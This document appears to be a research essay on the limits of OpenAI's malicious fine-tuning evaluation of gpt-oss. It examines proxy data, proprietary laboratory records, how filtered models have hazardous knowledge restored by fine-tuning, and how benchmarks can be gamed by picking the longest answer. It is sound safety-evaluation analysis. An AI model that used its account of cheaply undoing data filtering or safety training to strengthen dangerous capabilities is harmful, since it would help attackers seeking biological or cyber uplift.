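A state programme could have physical test results, which show whether something worked in practice. Expert opinion is a poor substitute for them. In cybersecurity, a state could have vulnerabilities that nobody else knows about and logs of real operations. OpenAI does not describe anything like these in its training data.

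### An upper bound for novices

Wallace and colleagues say that a novice probably couldn't have assembled some of their biology datasets, which took expertise to build. They argue that their result therefore helps them estimate an "upper bound" on novice uplift, the extra help that a novice could get from the model.

To see how the argument works, let C(D) be the capability a model reaches after training on data D. If a novice's data is no better than OpenAI's, and the novice is no better at training models, then

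C(D_novice) ≤ C(D_OpenAI)

If OpenAI's version of the model does not reach a dangerous level, the novice's version cannot either. This argument is sound, and OpenAI's better training methods strengthen it.

For a company with better data and equally good training methods, the inequality is reversed:

C(D_OpenAI) ≤ C(D_company)

Suppose OpenAI's model reaches 50 on some scale and 60 would be dangerous. A novice's model would reach 50 at most. If the company is at least as good at training as OpenAI, its model would reach at least 50, but the test doesn't show whether it would reach 52 or 70. If the company is worse at training, its model could fall below 50, so the result sets neither a lower nor an upper limit on the company's model.

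The upper bound is useful in biology, where OpenAI's High threshold concerns help for novices, but less so in cybersecurity, where Wallace and colleagues expect most catastrophic harm to come from advanced attackers who use AI to scale up their operations. These attackers are also the most likely to hold undisclosed vulnerabilities and operational logs, so OpenAI's data is weakest as a stand-in for the attackers it worries about most.

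Even in biology, the bound applies only to novices who train the model themselves, not to those who download a version trained on someone else's data.

### METR's biology start-up

A developer could increase the model's dual-use capabilities without malice. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and then releases the weights. This example fell outside OpenAI's threat model, and OpenAI did not ask METR about better-resourced actors who might increase these capabilities "accidentally or intentionally".

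Excluding the case made the study more manageable, but the case is plausible. A start-up might train gpt-oss on its own laboratory records to help customers plan and troubleshoot routine experiments, then publish the weights to attract users. A novice could then download a model trained on data OpenAI never had. The start-up might not have tested the model for dangerous capabilities because it thought of its product as a laboratory assistant.

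Specialising a model for harmless work can make it more dangerous, because harmless and harmful work often require the same skills. A model that has learned to work out why a cell culture died can do the same for other cultures, whatever the user intends to do with them. A model that has learned to find software flaws for programmers to fix can also help someone who wants to exploit such flaws.

This kind of specialisation can take little data. *BioTool* (2026) used about 5,600 examples to train small open models to query biomedical databases. A model with 4 billion parameters scored 15% higher than Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the best closed model tested. The comparison favours the small model, because its training examples came from the same dataset as the test questions and covered the same kind of query.

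Looking things up in a database is harmless in itself, but the related skill of using specialised biological software has more obvious risks. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that AI agents can already manage the first steps of using such tools. They warn that this could lower the expertise a user needs.

Specialised training can also make a model narrower. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to train small language models on biology tasks. When the number of passes through the training data increased from one to 16, one model's accuracy on familiar kinds of problem rose from about 78% to 91%. Its accuracy on unfamiliar kinds peaked after about four passes and then slipped. A start-up that trained its model intensively on one routine task might therefore add little to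 the model's hazardous abilities. The risk is greater when the start-up's ordinary work closely resembles hazardous work.

### How much proprietary data adds

Drug discovery offers the clearest recent evidence that private data can greatly improve a model. Five pharmaceutical companies jointly fine-tuned OpenFold3, an open counterpart to Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 that predicts the shapes of proteins and the molecules attached to them. According to Inc. Russia, a business publication, they used 20,167 confidential structures and tested the result on 1,056 others. Each company trained the model on its own premises and shared only the parameter changes, an arrangement called federated learning.

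The share of high-quality predictions rose from 36% to 52%, according to Apheris' *AISB Network Launches AISB Bind to Improve Prediction of How Molecules Bind*. Boltz-2, a rival open model, reached about 40%. The jointly trained model also beat the versions that individual companies had trained only on their own data.

The improvement was probably so large because little relevant data is public. The Protein Data Bank, the main public collection, has more than 200,000 structures, but one participant in the project estimates that only about 10,000 show a protein with a drug-like molecule. By that estimate, the companies contributed about twice as many relevant examples as the public had. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* gives an even lower share, saying that about 2% of public structures are paired with molecules. John Karanicolas of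 the drug company AbbVie says in Human Progress' *Drug Firms Are Building Their Own Version of AlphaFold* that his company has exactly the data the public collection lacks.

This result warrants caution because Apheris runs the network and has an interest in its success, the work has not been peer reviewed, and independent researchers can't freely test the model. OpenFold3 is also not a language model. It learns directly from measured structures, whereas gpt-oss would have to learn from written records or from tasks built from them.

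Apheris also expects negative results to be valuable. Four drug companies are contributing data to a second model, which will predict how tightly a molecule binds to a protein. Their data includes a very large number of experiments in which the molecule did not bind, and Apheris says such results are rarely available for training on an industrial scale. It expects the final models in early 2027, so nobody yet knows how much the negative results will help.

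Companies may also have better methods that they keep secret. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs published a technical report on a drug-discovery model that impressed scientists in the field, but according to Scientific American, the report gave little insight into how to achieve similar results. So outsiders can't easily tell how much of such a model's performance comes from private data and how much from better methods.

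For language models, the evidence is mixed. *TheBioCollection* (2026) reports that training a language model on a large collection of biology data raised its average score across biological tasks from 0.223 to 0.449. Most of the improvement came on tasks whose training data was structured output from software tools, rather than text resembling scientific papers. This is relevant to the comparison with a company because many of a company's records are structured measurements, while OpenAI describes its biology data mostly as questions and protocols.

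In contrast, *A Large Language Model for Chemistry and Retrosynthesis Predictions* (2025) reports that the score on university-level chemistry rose only from 79.17 to 83.33, with no general improvement in reasoning. The original model probably had most of the chemistry knowledge needed for the test already, which would have left little room for improvement.

*Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) comes closer to the case of private records because it trained language models on clinical text from several sources. It then tested how well they identified relationships between medical terms in a dataset from a source none of them had trained on. The jointly trained model scored 0.713, against 0.659 for one trained on a single source. Extracting information from clinical notes is much easier than diagnosing a failed experiment, so a gain on one doesn't guarantee a gain on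 the other.

Fine-tuning seems to help most when the data closely matches the task and the model has had little training on it. Troubleshooting laboratory work fits that description better than textbook chemistry does, and gpt-oss was furthest behind the experts on it. But none of these studies trained a language model on unpublished laboratory records and then tested it on troubleshooting. That experiment would provide the best evidence of what a company could do with gpt-oss.

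An organisation also has to turn its records into training data. According to *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction* (2026), a review of machine learning in materials science, the supply of expert-annotated data is often a greater obstacle to full fine-tuning than computing power. For example, a notebook entry about a failed experiment becomes a useful task only after someone works out why it failed. A company employs people who can do this, but it would have to take them away from other work.

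### Reasons the gap may matter little

The organisations with the best data may need a language model least. Zhang points out that an expert needs only marginal help from AI, while a novice may depend on it for tasks that experts find routine. In a 2026 trial that Zhang describes, novices with access to language models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity questions as novices with only web search. An expert who already answers half the questions correctly could at most double that score. A state programme with decades of test results probably also employs some of the scientists who produced them, and a model trained on those results would mostly give those scientists information they already had.

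This argument is fairly convincing for the most advanced programmes, but less so for programmes that have some good records and too few experts to use them. A model could help such a programme train new staff or search its old results. Zhang reports that, even after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

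Another argument is that extra data would add little to a model that has already had extensive training. The gpt-oss study gives this some support, because neither halving the biology data nor adding CTF training made much difference. But neither test involved the kinds of data that only a company or state would hold. A model that has learned almost everything it can from published biology may still have a lot to learn from unpublished failed experiments.

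Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at the research organisation RAND, calls getting information from a model "one small step" on a long pathway that also includes obtaining materials and building and testing a biological agent. She also thinks a model's safeguards won't by themselves slow down a sophisticated state with a bioweapons programme. If she is right, underestimating what a state could do with gpt-oss would be a less serious mistake, because withholding the weights probably wouldn't stop the programme either.

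Brent and McKelvey (2025) think models can help with more of the pathway. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, they argue that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. If so, the physical steps offer less protection than Guerra's description implies. But their argument also makes proprietary data seem less important, because the general models they discuss did not need it.

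The difficulty of physical work is much less reassuring in cybersecurity. An attack on a network also has many steps, but a model can carry them out itself on a computer, as Claude Mythos Preview did in AISI's 32-step test.

None of these arguments rules out METR's start-up scenario. The start-up would have both the data and a commercial reason to train the model, and releasing the weights would benefit novices, who need the help most.

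## How far off can the estimate be, and in which direction?

A worst-case fine-tuning test can be wrong in either direction. It may understate the danger if an attacker has useful data that the developer lacks, because the attacker's model may be more capable than the one tested. It will overstate the danger if the training tasks closely resemble the test questions, because the score will rise by more than the model's real skill. It will also tend to overstate what attackers could do if the developer is much better than they are at training models. For gpt-oss, the evidence suggests that OpenAI's specialist biology data made little difference to the scores, but it doesn't show how much difference better data would have made.

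### How the errors combine

Let S be the score in the developer's test, D the true skill of the developer's fine-tuned model, and A the true skill of the model an attacker would produce, all on the same scale. The total error is S − A, which has two parts:

S − A = (S − D) + (D − A)

The first part, S − D, is measurement error. It is positive if the model has learned tricks that work only on the test, and negative if the test lacks help that a real user would have, such as the websites OpenAI blocked. The second part, D − A, is the real difference between the two models. It is negative if the attacker has better data, and positive if the developer has better training methods.

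Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker's model would have a true skill of 55 and the developer's model has 48, but the test gives the developer's model 53. The estimate is only 2 points too low, because the test overstates skill by 5 points, which offsets most of the 7-point gap between the models. If the developer fixed the test, the score would drop to 48 and the estimate would be 7 points too low. OpenAI was right to fix the early version of ProtocolQA, which had made models look too capable, but the fix removed an error that could have partly offset any weakness in the training data.

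An attacker's model might also do better for reasons unrelated to data. Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss fairly simple tools, and they point out that specialised software, a combination of AI models, or a system that delegates parts of a task could have raised its scores. Attackers can also train on the outputs of stronger models, as Wallace and colleagues did in one cybersecurity experiment.

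### Training on tasks that resemble the test

A model can improve on a test without learning anything about the subject. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) studied whether removing hazardous text from training data makes open-weight models safer. It found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right. Random guessing among the four options would get 25%.

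O'Brien and colleagues had an AI model rewrite biology documents to make them false, then trained their own models on the false versions. They expected this to lower scores on biology questions, but scores often went up. They suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit shortcuts in the questions.

OpenAI trained gpt-oss on WMDP's biology questions, so the model could have learned to favour long answers. That habit would help little on ProtocolQA or TroubleshootingBench, where the model has to write its own answer. It could help on Tacit Knowledge and three of SecureBio's four tests, where the model chooses from a list of options. The scores are therefore more likely to overstate gpt-oss's ability on the tests where it did well than on those where it fell short of the experts.

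Developers can check whether a question's answer is guessable by giving a model the answer options without the question. O'Brien and colleagues did this with three other models and discarded every question that all three could guess, which left 868 questions.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Missing data is harder to check for, but a developer can get some idea of the effect by training on different amounts of the data it has. All the numbers in this example are invented, including the 54% threshold, which is unrelated to the ProtocolQA baseline that is also 54%.

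A developer trains three copies of a model on 250, 500 and 1,000 tasks. They score 40%, 43% and 46%, and the developer would consider a model dangerous at 54%. Each doubling of the data has added 3 points. If that continues, the score after training on n tasks will be

score = 46 + 3 × log₂(n / 1,000)

The model is 8 points short of the threshold. At 3 points per doubling, an attacker would need to double the 1,000 tasks 8/3 (about 2.7) times, to 1,000 × 2^(8/3), or about 6,350 tasks.

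If each task cost $550, ten times the cost of a WMDP question, 6,350 tasks would cost about $3.5 million. OpenAI assumed its attacker could spend a seven-figure sum on computing alone. The developer in this example should conclude that a rich attacker could reach the threshold, even though the developer's best model is well below it.

The answer is very sensitive to the gain per doubling, as the table shows.

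| Gain per doubling | Tasks needed to reach 54% | Cost at $550 a task |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 16,000 | $8.8 million |
| 3 points | About 6,350 | $3.5 million |
| 4 points | 4,000 | $2.2 million |

The estimate can easily be off by one point. On a 500-question test, a score near 46% has a standard error of about 2 points, although part of that error cancels when every copy answers the same questions.

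The gains may also level off. Suppose the next doubling adds 2 points, the one after that 1 point, then half a point, and so on. The score will approach 50% and never reach the threshold, however many tasks the attacker buys. The developer's three results would be the same in this case, so the developer can only find out whether the gains will level off by training on more tasks.

The extrapolation is too pessimistic when performance levels off, and too optimistic when the attacker has data on skills that the developer's tasks leave out. Suppose half the test questions need skill X and half need skill Y, a model with no special training gets 30% on both, and the developer's tasks exercise only X.

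| Training tasks | Score on X | Score on Y | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 on X | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| 500 on X | 56% | 30% | 43% |
| 1,000 on X | 62% | 30% | 46% |
| 500 on X and 500 on Y | 56% | 56% | 56% |

The first three rows give the same overall scores as before, so the developer would again estimate that an attacker needs about 6,350 tasks. But if Y responds to training as X does, an attacker who splits 1,000 tasks equally between the two skills scores 56% and passes the threshold with no more data than the developer had.

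A developer could notice this by reporting scores on X and Y separately, since a skill that doesn't improve at all suggests that the data doesn't cover it. But if the test also left out Y, the results wouldn't reveal the problem. This is a real possibility for gpt-oss, because the people who choose the training tasks and the people who write the tests can easily overlook the same skill.

### Whether better training can replace better data

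Better training methods can make up for a smaller dataset, provided the dataset covers the right skills. OpenAI describes its methods for malicious fine-tuning as "field-leading". If a developer learns as much from 1,000 tasks as an attacker would from 2,000, the attacker would need 2,000 tasks to get the 46% that the developer gets in the first version of the example, and about 12,700 to reach the threshold.

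Better training methods can't do much about skills that the dataset leaves out, because they only increase what the model learns from the tasks it is given. If success depends on a fact that is neither in the model nor on any page it can open, more practice won't supply it.

For gpt-oss, OpenAI's methods probably compensated quite well for a shortage of ordinary tasks, such as CTF challenges similar to those it already had. But they probably did little to replace information that only some companies and states hold, such as records of failed experiments or undisclosed software flaws.

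### How much the biology data added

The August 2025 paper by Wallace and colleagues has no run without the specialist biology data, but the ICLR 2026 version appears to include one. The scores below come from a third-party summary of the ICLR version.

| Test | Without biology data | With biology data | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | 66.9 | 71.5 | +4.6 |
| ProtocolQA | 25.6 | 28.2 | +2.6 |
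| TroubleshootingBench | 24.6 | 25.7 | +1.1 |
| Tacit Knowledge | 75.4 | 75.7 | +0.3 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.5 | 48.8 | +0.3 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 54.2 | 53.6 | −0.6 |
| World-class Biology | 49.6 | 47.9 | −1.7 |
| Virology Troubleshooting | 38.2 | 36.4 | −1.8 |

These figures are somewhat uncertain because they are second-hand and the summary is inconsistent about whether gpt-oss or o3 did better on Tacit Knowledge. If they are roughly right, they support Wallace and colleagues' remark that most of the improvement in biology came from anti-refusal training and the browser.

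Scores rose on all four of OpenAI's own tests and fell slightly, on average, on SecureBio's, as would be expected if some of the training data resembled OpenAI's tests. The largest gain was on a test from Gryphon Scientific, which also helped make one of the training sets. However, scores hardly changed on Tacit Knowledge, another Gryphon test, and differences this small could easily be due to chance.

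The ProtocolQA result gives a rough idea of how much better an attacker's data would have to be. Without the biology data, gpt-oss scored 16.4 points below the median expert's 42%, and adding the data closed 2.6 points of that gap. An attacker's data would have to raise the score more than six times as much to match the median expert, and about eleven times as much to reach 54%. More data of the same kind seems unlikely to do that, but a different kind, such as records of real failures, might.

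### The comparison with o4-mini

gpt-oss matched o4-mini on biology tests after seeing about half as much biology-related data in pretraining. Wallace and colleagues had expected o4-mini to do better, because the two were also about equal on GPQA and on AIME, a mathematics competition.

Halving the data is only one step on the scale used in the worked example. If each doubling added 3 points, o4-mini would have led by about 3 points, and Wallace and colleagues say that some of their confidence intervals are several points wide. The comparison therefore makes a large effect unlikely but could have missed a modest one. A modest effect adds up over several doublings, so an attacker with eight times as much data would gain 9 points at the same rate.

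The comparison may also not measure the effect of the hazardous documents that OpenAI filtered out of gpt-oss's pretraining data. Wallace and colleagues don't say whether o4-mini's data went through the same filter. If it did, neither model had seen those documents.

OpenAI may have more useful results that it hasn't published. According to METR, an early draft of the study included preliminary results from malicious fine-tuning of o4-mini. Comparing how much both models improved after training on the same specialist data would show whether a model with less biology in its pretraining gains more from fine-tuning.

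### What happens when developers remove hazardous text

Other researchers have found that removing data from pretraining has a clear effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic used a classifier to find harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models from scratch without it. On a test of harmful capabilities, accuracy above random guessing fell by 33%. For example, if guessing scored 25% and the unfiltered model scored 55%, the filtered model would score about 45%.

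Casper and colleagues contrast results like this with those for gpt-oss and suggest that the details of the filtering matter. They add that model cards often leave out how much data the developer removed, so outsiders can't easily tell why one filter worked and another didn't.

O'Brien and colleagues went further and tried to put the knowledge back. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (short pieces of text) each. They used unfiltered data for one model and removed documents related to biological threats from the data for the others. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training.

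The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on scientific text about the missing subject, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this much better than models protected by other methods, whose protections attackers can usually undo within several hundred steps. The text suited the attack well because the researchers had used the same collection to decide which keywords to filter out.

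A developer that fine-tuned one of these filtered models on a small proxy dataset for a few hundred steps would probably see little improvement and might conclude that the model had little dangerous potential. An attacker who trained it for longer on a large, relevant dataset could improve it more. A small proxy dataset is therefore more likely to mislead a developer about a heavily filtered model than about one that already has the knowledge and only needs to be trained to stop refusing.

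A model with a browser can look up public information that was filtered out of its training data. The filtered models did well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer, and none of the defences the researchers tried withstood fine-tuning combined with such passages.

*Deep Ignorance* is a limited guide to gpt-oss because its models were far smaller, its fine-tuning trained them to predict text and did not use RL, and its tests mostly measured factual knowledge. It shows that facts missing from pretraining can be slow to restore, but it doesn't show how many tasks it takes to teach a model to plan or troubleshoot.

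### An experiment that compares proxy data with the real thing

The most direct evidence about proxy data comes from models trained on protein sequences instead of text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) describes models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters that learn to fill in hidden parts of these sequences. The team, which included researchers from AISI and the University of Oxford, trained some models on all the available proteins and others only on non-viral proteins.

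Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins, especially the larger models, but left them about as good on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences almost entirely restored performance, and the computing cost less than $80 even for the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100, assuming the attacker already has a suitable dataset. They consider this a low price, whereas O'Brien and colleagues present it as strong resistance.

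One part of the study closely resembles the problem of a developer who lacks viral data and has to train on non-viral data instead. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered 3-billion-parameter model on laboratory measurements of how mutations affect non-viral proteins. They then tested how well the model ranked the effects of mutations in viral proteins, on a scale where 0 means no relation to the measured ranking and 1 means a perfect match.

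Fine-tuning on the permitted data raised the filtered model's score from 0.141 to 0.214, a gain of 0.073. Another copy, which had first trained on the missing viral sequences, scored roughly 0.305 after the same fine-tuning, about as well as the unfiltered model. Somebody who also had the viral sequences could therefore gain about 0.164, so a developer who relied on the permitted data would have found less than half of the possible improvement.

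Maiwald and colleagues report a more favourable result. Fine-tuning on the permitted data closed 63% of the gap, compared with 82% when the data also included measurements of viral proteins. They measure that gap against the unfiltered model before any fine-tuning. An attacker would fine-tune too, so the comparison after fine-tuning is more relevant to a worst-case test.

They repeated the test on 16 sets of measurements for proteins unrelated to those in the fine-tuning data. The permitted data closed only 33% of the gap in this test, and the mixture closed 51%. Both datasets therefore looked better in the first test, which is the kind of overstatement to expect when training and test data are similar.

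These percentages don't carry over to gpt-oss, because a protein model learns patterns in sequences and can't explain a laboratory procedure. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, so chance may account for some of the differences. They also stress that their tests measure predictions about proteins, not the ability to cause harm. They leave out the cost of finding the data because most of the relevant sequences are public. For a language model that needs private laboratory records, finding the data could be the most expensive part.

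Their design would still be useful for language models because it compares the same model with and without the data a developer lacks. None of the gpt-oss results include this comparison.

### The missing experiments

OpenAI could measure how much its data limited its results by removing the data sources one at a time and retraining the model after each removal, or by training on different amounts of data and plotting the scores, as in the worked example. Neither the August 2025 paper nor the summary of the ICLR version describes either experiment. METR's six most urgent recommendations to OpenAI didn't include them, although one was to plot how scores rise with more computing at test time.

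Removing sources one at a time would show whether, for example, the synthetic protocol errors had any effect, but the results can mislead when the model learns the same skill from two sources. If it learned to read protocols carefully from both BioLP-bench and the synthetic errors, removing either one might not change the score, even though removing both would lower it. A developer should therefore also train on each source alone.

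A larger problem is that the tests are too small. The 2.6 points that all the biology data added on ProtocolQA amount to about three of its 108 questions. Splitting such a small gain among several sources would leave differences too small to detect. OpenAI could easily reduce this problem by using all 156 TroubleshootingBench questions, since comparing two versions of a model doesn't require a human baseline.

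Plotting scores against the amount of data would be easiest in cybersecurity, where OpenAI had 264 similar challenges. In biology, the developer would have to shrink every source in proportion, or the effect of a changed mixture could be mistaken for the effect of having less data. The developer should also train each copy of the model until its score on separate tasks stops improving. Otherwise, a copy might do badly because it trained too briefly rather than because it had too little data.

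Neither experiment would show the effect of skills that the data leaves out entirely. A developer could estimate the effect of one such gap by withholding data that it does have. For example, it could train one model on all the data and another on everything except the laboratory protocols, then compare their troubleshooting scores. OpenAI's cybersecurity data would be poorly suited to this test because all the challenges together barely changed the score. Troubleshooting would be a better choice if the developer had enough expert-written tasks that including them made a clear difference.

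## Can outsiders check or improve a dataset that cannot be published?

Outsiders can check and improve such a dataset if the developer shows it to them in confidence. OpenAI did this to a limited extent with gpt-oss. Three outside reviewers saw details of the training data while OpenAI could still change it, and OpenAI added a set of tasks after they commented. But the reviewers worked quickly, under confidentiality, and largely from descriptions of the data, so their review is only weak evidence that the data was good.

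### What the reviewers saw

The reviewers were METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a computer scientist who studies whether AI agents can exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI gave them an early draft of the study, unpublished details of the fine-tuning datasets, test results from an earlier trial of malicious fine-tuning on o4-mini, and a one-hour question session with the researchers. METR says it also received a detailed description of the data mix and the specific tasks, and transcripts of the fine-tuned o4-mini taking the tests.

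Neither organisation mentions giving the reviewers the datasets. A reviewer can tell from a good description that a skill is missing, but has to read the tasks to find wrong answer keys or planted errors that are too easy to spot.

The reviewers commented before OpenAI ran its experiments on gpt-oss, so OpenAI could act on their advice about data. If they had seen only the finished results, they could have done little more than say what OpenAI should have done differently.

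### What OpenAI changed

The reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI says it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers marked as high urgency. Most of the changes concerned tests and reporting. For example, OpenAI updated an old virology test, explained how it calculated its expert baselines, and separated failures caused by refusals from those caused by lack of ability.

The main change to the training data was the addition of laboratory protocols with planted errors. METR describes this as OpenAI's response to METR's request for data more like ProtocolQA, and OpenAI lists it among the changes it made after the review. Wallace and colleagues instead say they built the set because their initial experiments showed that debugging protocols was the model's weakest skill relative to experts. Both accounts could be true, since the reviewers had seen early results and could have noticed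 the same weakness.

The new data doesn't seem to have affected the verdict, because all the specialist biology data together raised the ProtocolQA score by only 2.6 points. OpenAI also says it tried datasets similar to ProtocolQA "to confirm no harmful uplift", which is a little odd because a worst-case test should try to produce as much uplift as possible. This may just be clumsy wording, but a team that expects a reassuring result may stop improving its data once it gets one.

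OpenAI rejected three high-urgency recommendations, none of them about training data:

- Reviewers wanted every test to use best-of-N, in which a model produces several answers and the best one counts. OpenAI had tried this on some tests and expected little further gain.
- They wanted to drop ProtocolQA, which OpenAI kept because no other test gave the same information.
- They wanted an estimate of how much an open model could help an attacker when a closed model refuses. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refuse its harmless substitute tasks, so the comparison would reveal little about real malicious ones.

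That leaves eight recommendations that OpenAI neither acted on nor discussed in the model card. METR says OpenAI did explain its decisions to METR.

### Why the counts don't match

METR made 17 of the recommendations and published its own tally of what happened to them.

| Type of recommendation | Made | Implemented | High-urgency ones implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 7 | 5 | 4 of 4 |
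| Additional tests | 6 | 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Mitigations | 1 | 0 | None made |
| Other information | 3 | 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Total | 17 | 8 | 5 of 6 |

METR also writes that OpenAI indicated in the model card that it had incorporated 9 of the 17 recommendations. The card gives only combined figures for all the reviewers, and METR's table adds up to 8. The most likely explanation is that METR classed one request, for clear criteria for High capability, as partially addressed and included it in the 9. Alternatively, METR may have confused its total with OpenAI's "9 of 12" for high-urgency recommendations.

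OpenAI's figures don't match METR's either. OpenAI reports 22 recommendations from all reviewers, 12 of them urgent. METR made 17, six of them urgent, which would leave the other reviewers with five recommendations but six urgent ones, an impossible result. OpenAI may have merged overlapping recommendations and counted one as urgent if any reviewer had marked it urgent. OpenAI also says it acted on 11 recommendations but lists ten.

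These discrepancies are minor, and by either organisation's count OpenAI addressed most of the urgent requests. But readers can't resolve the discrepancies, because neither organisation published the full list.

### Limits of the review

OpenAI's limit of 14 business days for carrying out a recommendation favoured training data that a language model could generate over data that experts would have to write. But the limit may not have been the only obstacle to using expert-written data. OpenAI lists a new protocol test, apparently TroubleshootingBench, among its responses to the review, so it either obtained expert-written questions around that time or had already started collecting them. It used those questions for testing and relied on o3 for the new training data.

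The nondisclosure agreement required METR to get OpenAI's approval before publishing its account. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but it made one material edit, removing a comparison between the published study and the earlier draft because OpenAI considers drafts confidential. The comparison concerned OpenAI's response to the request for clear criteria for High capability, the one urgent request that METR considered only partly met. METR's account came out eleven weeks after the weights, too late to influence anyone's view of whether OpenAI should release them.

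OpenAI did not tell METR its thresholds for High capability, which made it harder to judge how good the data needed to be. Mediocre data may be enough to show that a model 20 points below the threshold is safe to release, but slightly better data could change the verdict for a model 2 points below. METR would prefer developers to publish fixed thresholds. As a compromise, it suggests that developers update their thresholds regularly and share each version with the public or outside reviewers before testing begins.

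The study later appeared at ICLR 2026, a peer-reviewed machine learning conference. Conference reviewers mainly judge the paper and would not normally inspect hazardous training data.

### What a closer inspection could find

Outside experts could check a random sample of tasks on the developer's premises. If 5% of all the answer keys were wrong, the chance that a sample of 60 tasks contained no wrong ones would be 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. So if experts checked 60 tasks and found no errors, they could be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of the keys were wrong. At an hour per task, this would take 60 hours, which fits within OpenAI's 14 business days.

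Reviewers could look for gaps by comparing the skills the dataset covers with a list of the barriers that stop real attackers, since a sample can't show what the full dataset is missing.

Outsiders could also use private tests that the developer did not write. SecureBio's tests partly served this purpose for gpt-oss. If the data clearly raised scores on the developer's tests but not on the private ones, it probably did little more than prepare the model for the developer's tests.

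Developers can publish a good deal about a dataset without publishing any tasks. They can report the number of tasks in each group, how often the model trained on them, the error rate in a checked sample, and the model's scores when each group is left out of training. These figures would help readers and be of very little use to an attacker.

Readers would still have to trust that the developer trained on the same data the reviewers had checked. Casper and colleagues describe cryptographic methods that let a developer prove it trained a model in a particular way without revealing the details. In principle, a developer could use these methods to show that the tested model was trained on the inspected dataset, although they would not show whether the dataset was any good.

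### Letting data holders run the fine-tuning

Reviewers can only improve a dataset with material they can share. A company with records of years of failed experiments won't give them to OpenAI, but it might train a copy of the model on them and report how much the scores changed. This would directly test what proprietary data adds.

The company would need engineers and substantial computing power. OpenAI says gpt-oss-120b can run on a single 80-gigabyte chip, but training it takes considerably more. The company would also lack OpenAI's training system. If the scores didn't rise, it would be hard to tell whether the records were useless or the company had trained the model badly.

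The company could upload its records to the developer's own fine-tuning service, but then the developer would see them. Casper and colleagues discuss a possible compromise called split learning, in which part of the model runs on the user's machines and part on the developer's. Researchers have mostly used split learning to run large models on small devices or to keep users' inputs private. The two sides have to communicate constantly, which slows the model down. Researchers also don't understand well how easily an attacker could reconstruct the hidden part of a large model.

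The main objection is that if the experiment succeeded, the company would have a model more dangerous than any the developer had made, possibly on less secure computers, and would gain little from taking that risk. Theft of the original weights would matter less than usual because the developer plans to publish them anyway, but the retrained copy would need strong protection.

Once the weights are public, a company can do this without the developer's permission. The result would come too late for that release, but it would help the developer decide how much to trust its proxy data for the next one.

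### Testing by governments

A government laboratory might fine-tune a model on data that no company would share, such as classified test results or undisclosed software vulnerabilities, then tell the developer only whether the model had become dangerous. The laboratory would need secure computers powerful enough for the training and staff with both security clearance and experience in RL. Such people are probably scarce.

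Developers and the public would have to accept the test result without seeing the evidence, and that result is hard to trust when the government may have its own interest in it. An intelligence agency that trained a model on vulnerabilities it keeps secret would be building a tool that its own hackers might want to use. A Chinese developer is also unlikely to give unreleased weights to a US agency, or an American developer to a Chinese one, so no single government could test every important open model.

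Government schemes may also exclude open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* says that a new voluntary White House framework reviews certain closed models for cyber risk but reportedly did not cover open ones when the article appeared.

An independent organisation might be easier to trust. RAND's *Canary* describes a joint project with METR, funded mainly by a philanthropic grant, to develop pre-release tests for AI systems. The project combines RAND's research experience with METR's technical skills, so it could be a reasonable choice for this work, but RAND's description covers evaluation in general and doesn't mention fine-tuning on restricted data.

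### Sharing one secured dataset

Developers could split the cost of one good dataset. At $550 a task, the price assumed in earlier examples, 5,000 tasks would cost $2.75 million, or $550,000 for each of five developers. They would also need to pay for storage, security and regular updates.

A shared dataset would make results easier to compare. Casper and colleagues report that developers have no standard procedure for testing models against tampering, and that the contents of a fine-tuning dataset strongly affect how well an attack works. If two developers use different data, a difference between their scores may come from the data rather than the models. Arguments about marginal risk usually assume that fine-tuning raises both models' scores equally, and the developers could check this if they used the same data.

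The strongest argument against sharing is that a single theft would give an attacker the whole collection. A collection good enough to make up for the weaknesses of proxy data would be valuable to the attackers it is meant to simulate, and each additional developer with a copy would make a leak more likely. Export rules would also complicate sharing between countries.

A developer who knew the tasks could also make its model resist training on them without making it safer against other data. One trusted organisation could reduce both this problem and the risk of theft by keeping the dataset and fine-tuning each developer's model on it. But developers would have to give that organisation their unreleased weights, and every test would miss whatever the organisation's experts had overlooked.

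### Adding a safety margin

A developer that can't get better data can try to allow for its absence. If S is the score of its own fine-tuned model, T is the level it considers dangerous, and m is the extra that an attacker might gain from better data, it releases the weights only if

S + m < T

Tse and colleagues recommend similar caution. They would set lower thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones, because more people can modify an open model and the developer can't control how they use it. They also want developers to state that their risk estimates for open models are less certain. They don't say how much lower the thresholds should be or link the difference to missing training data.

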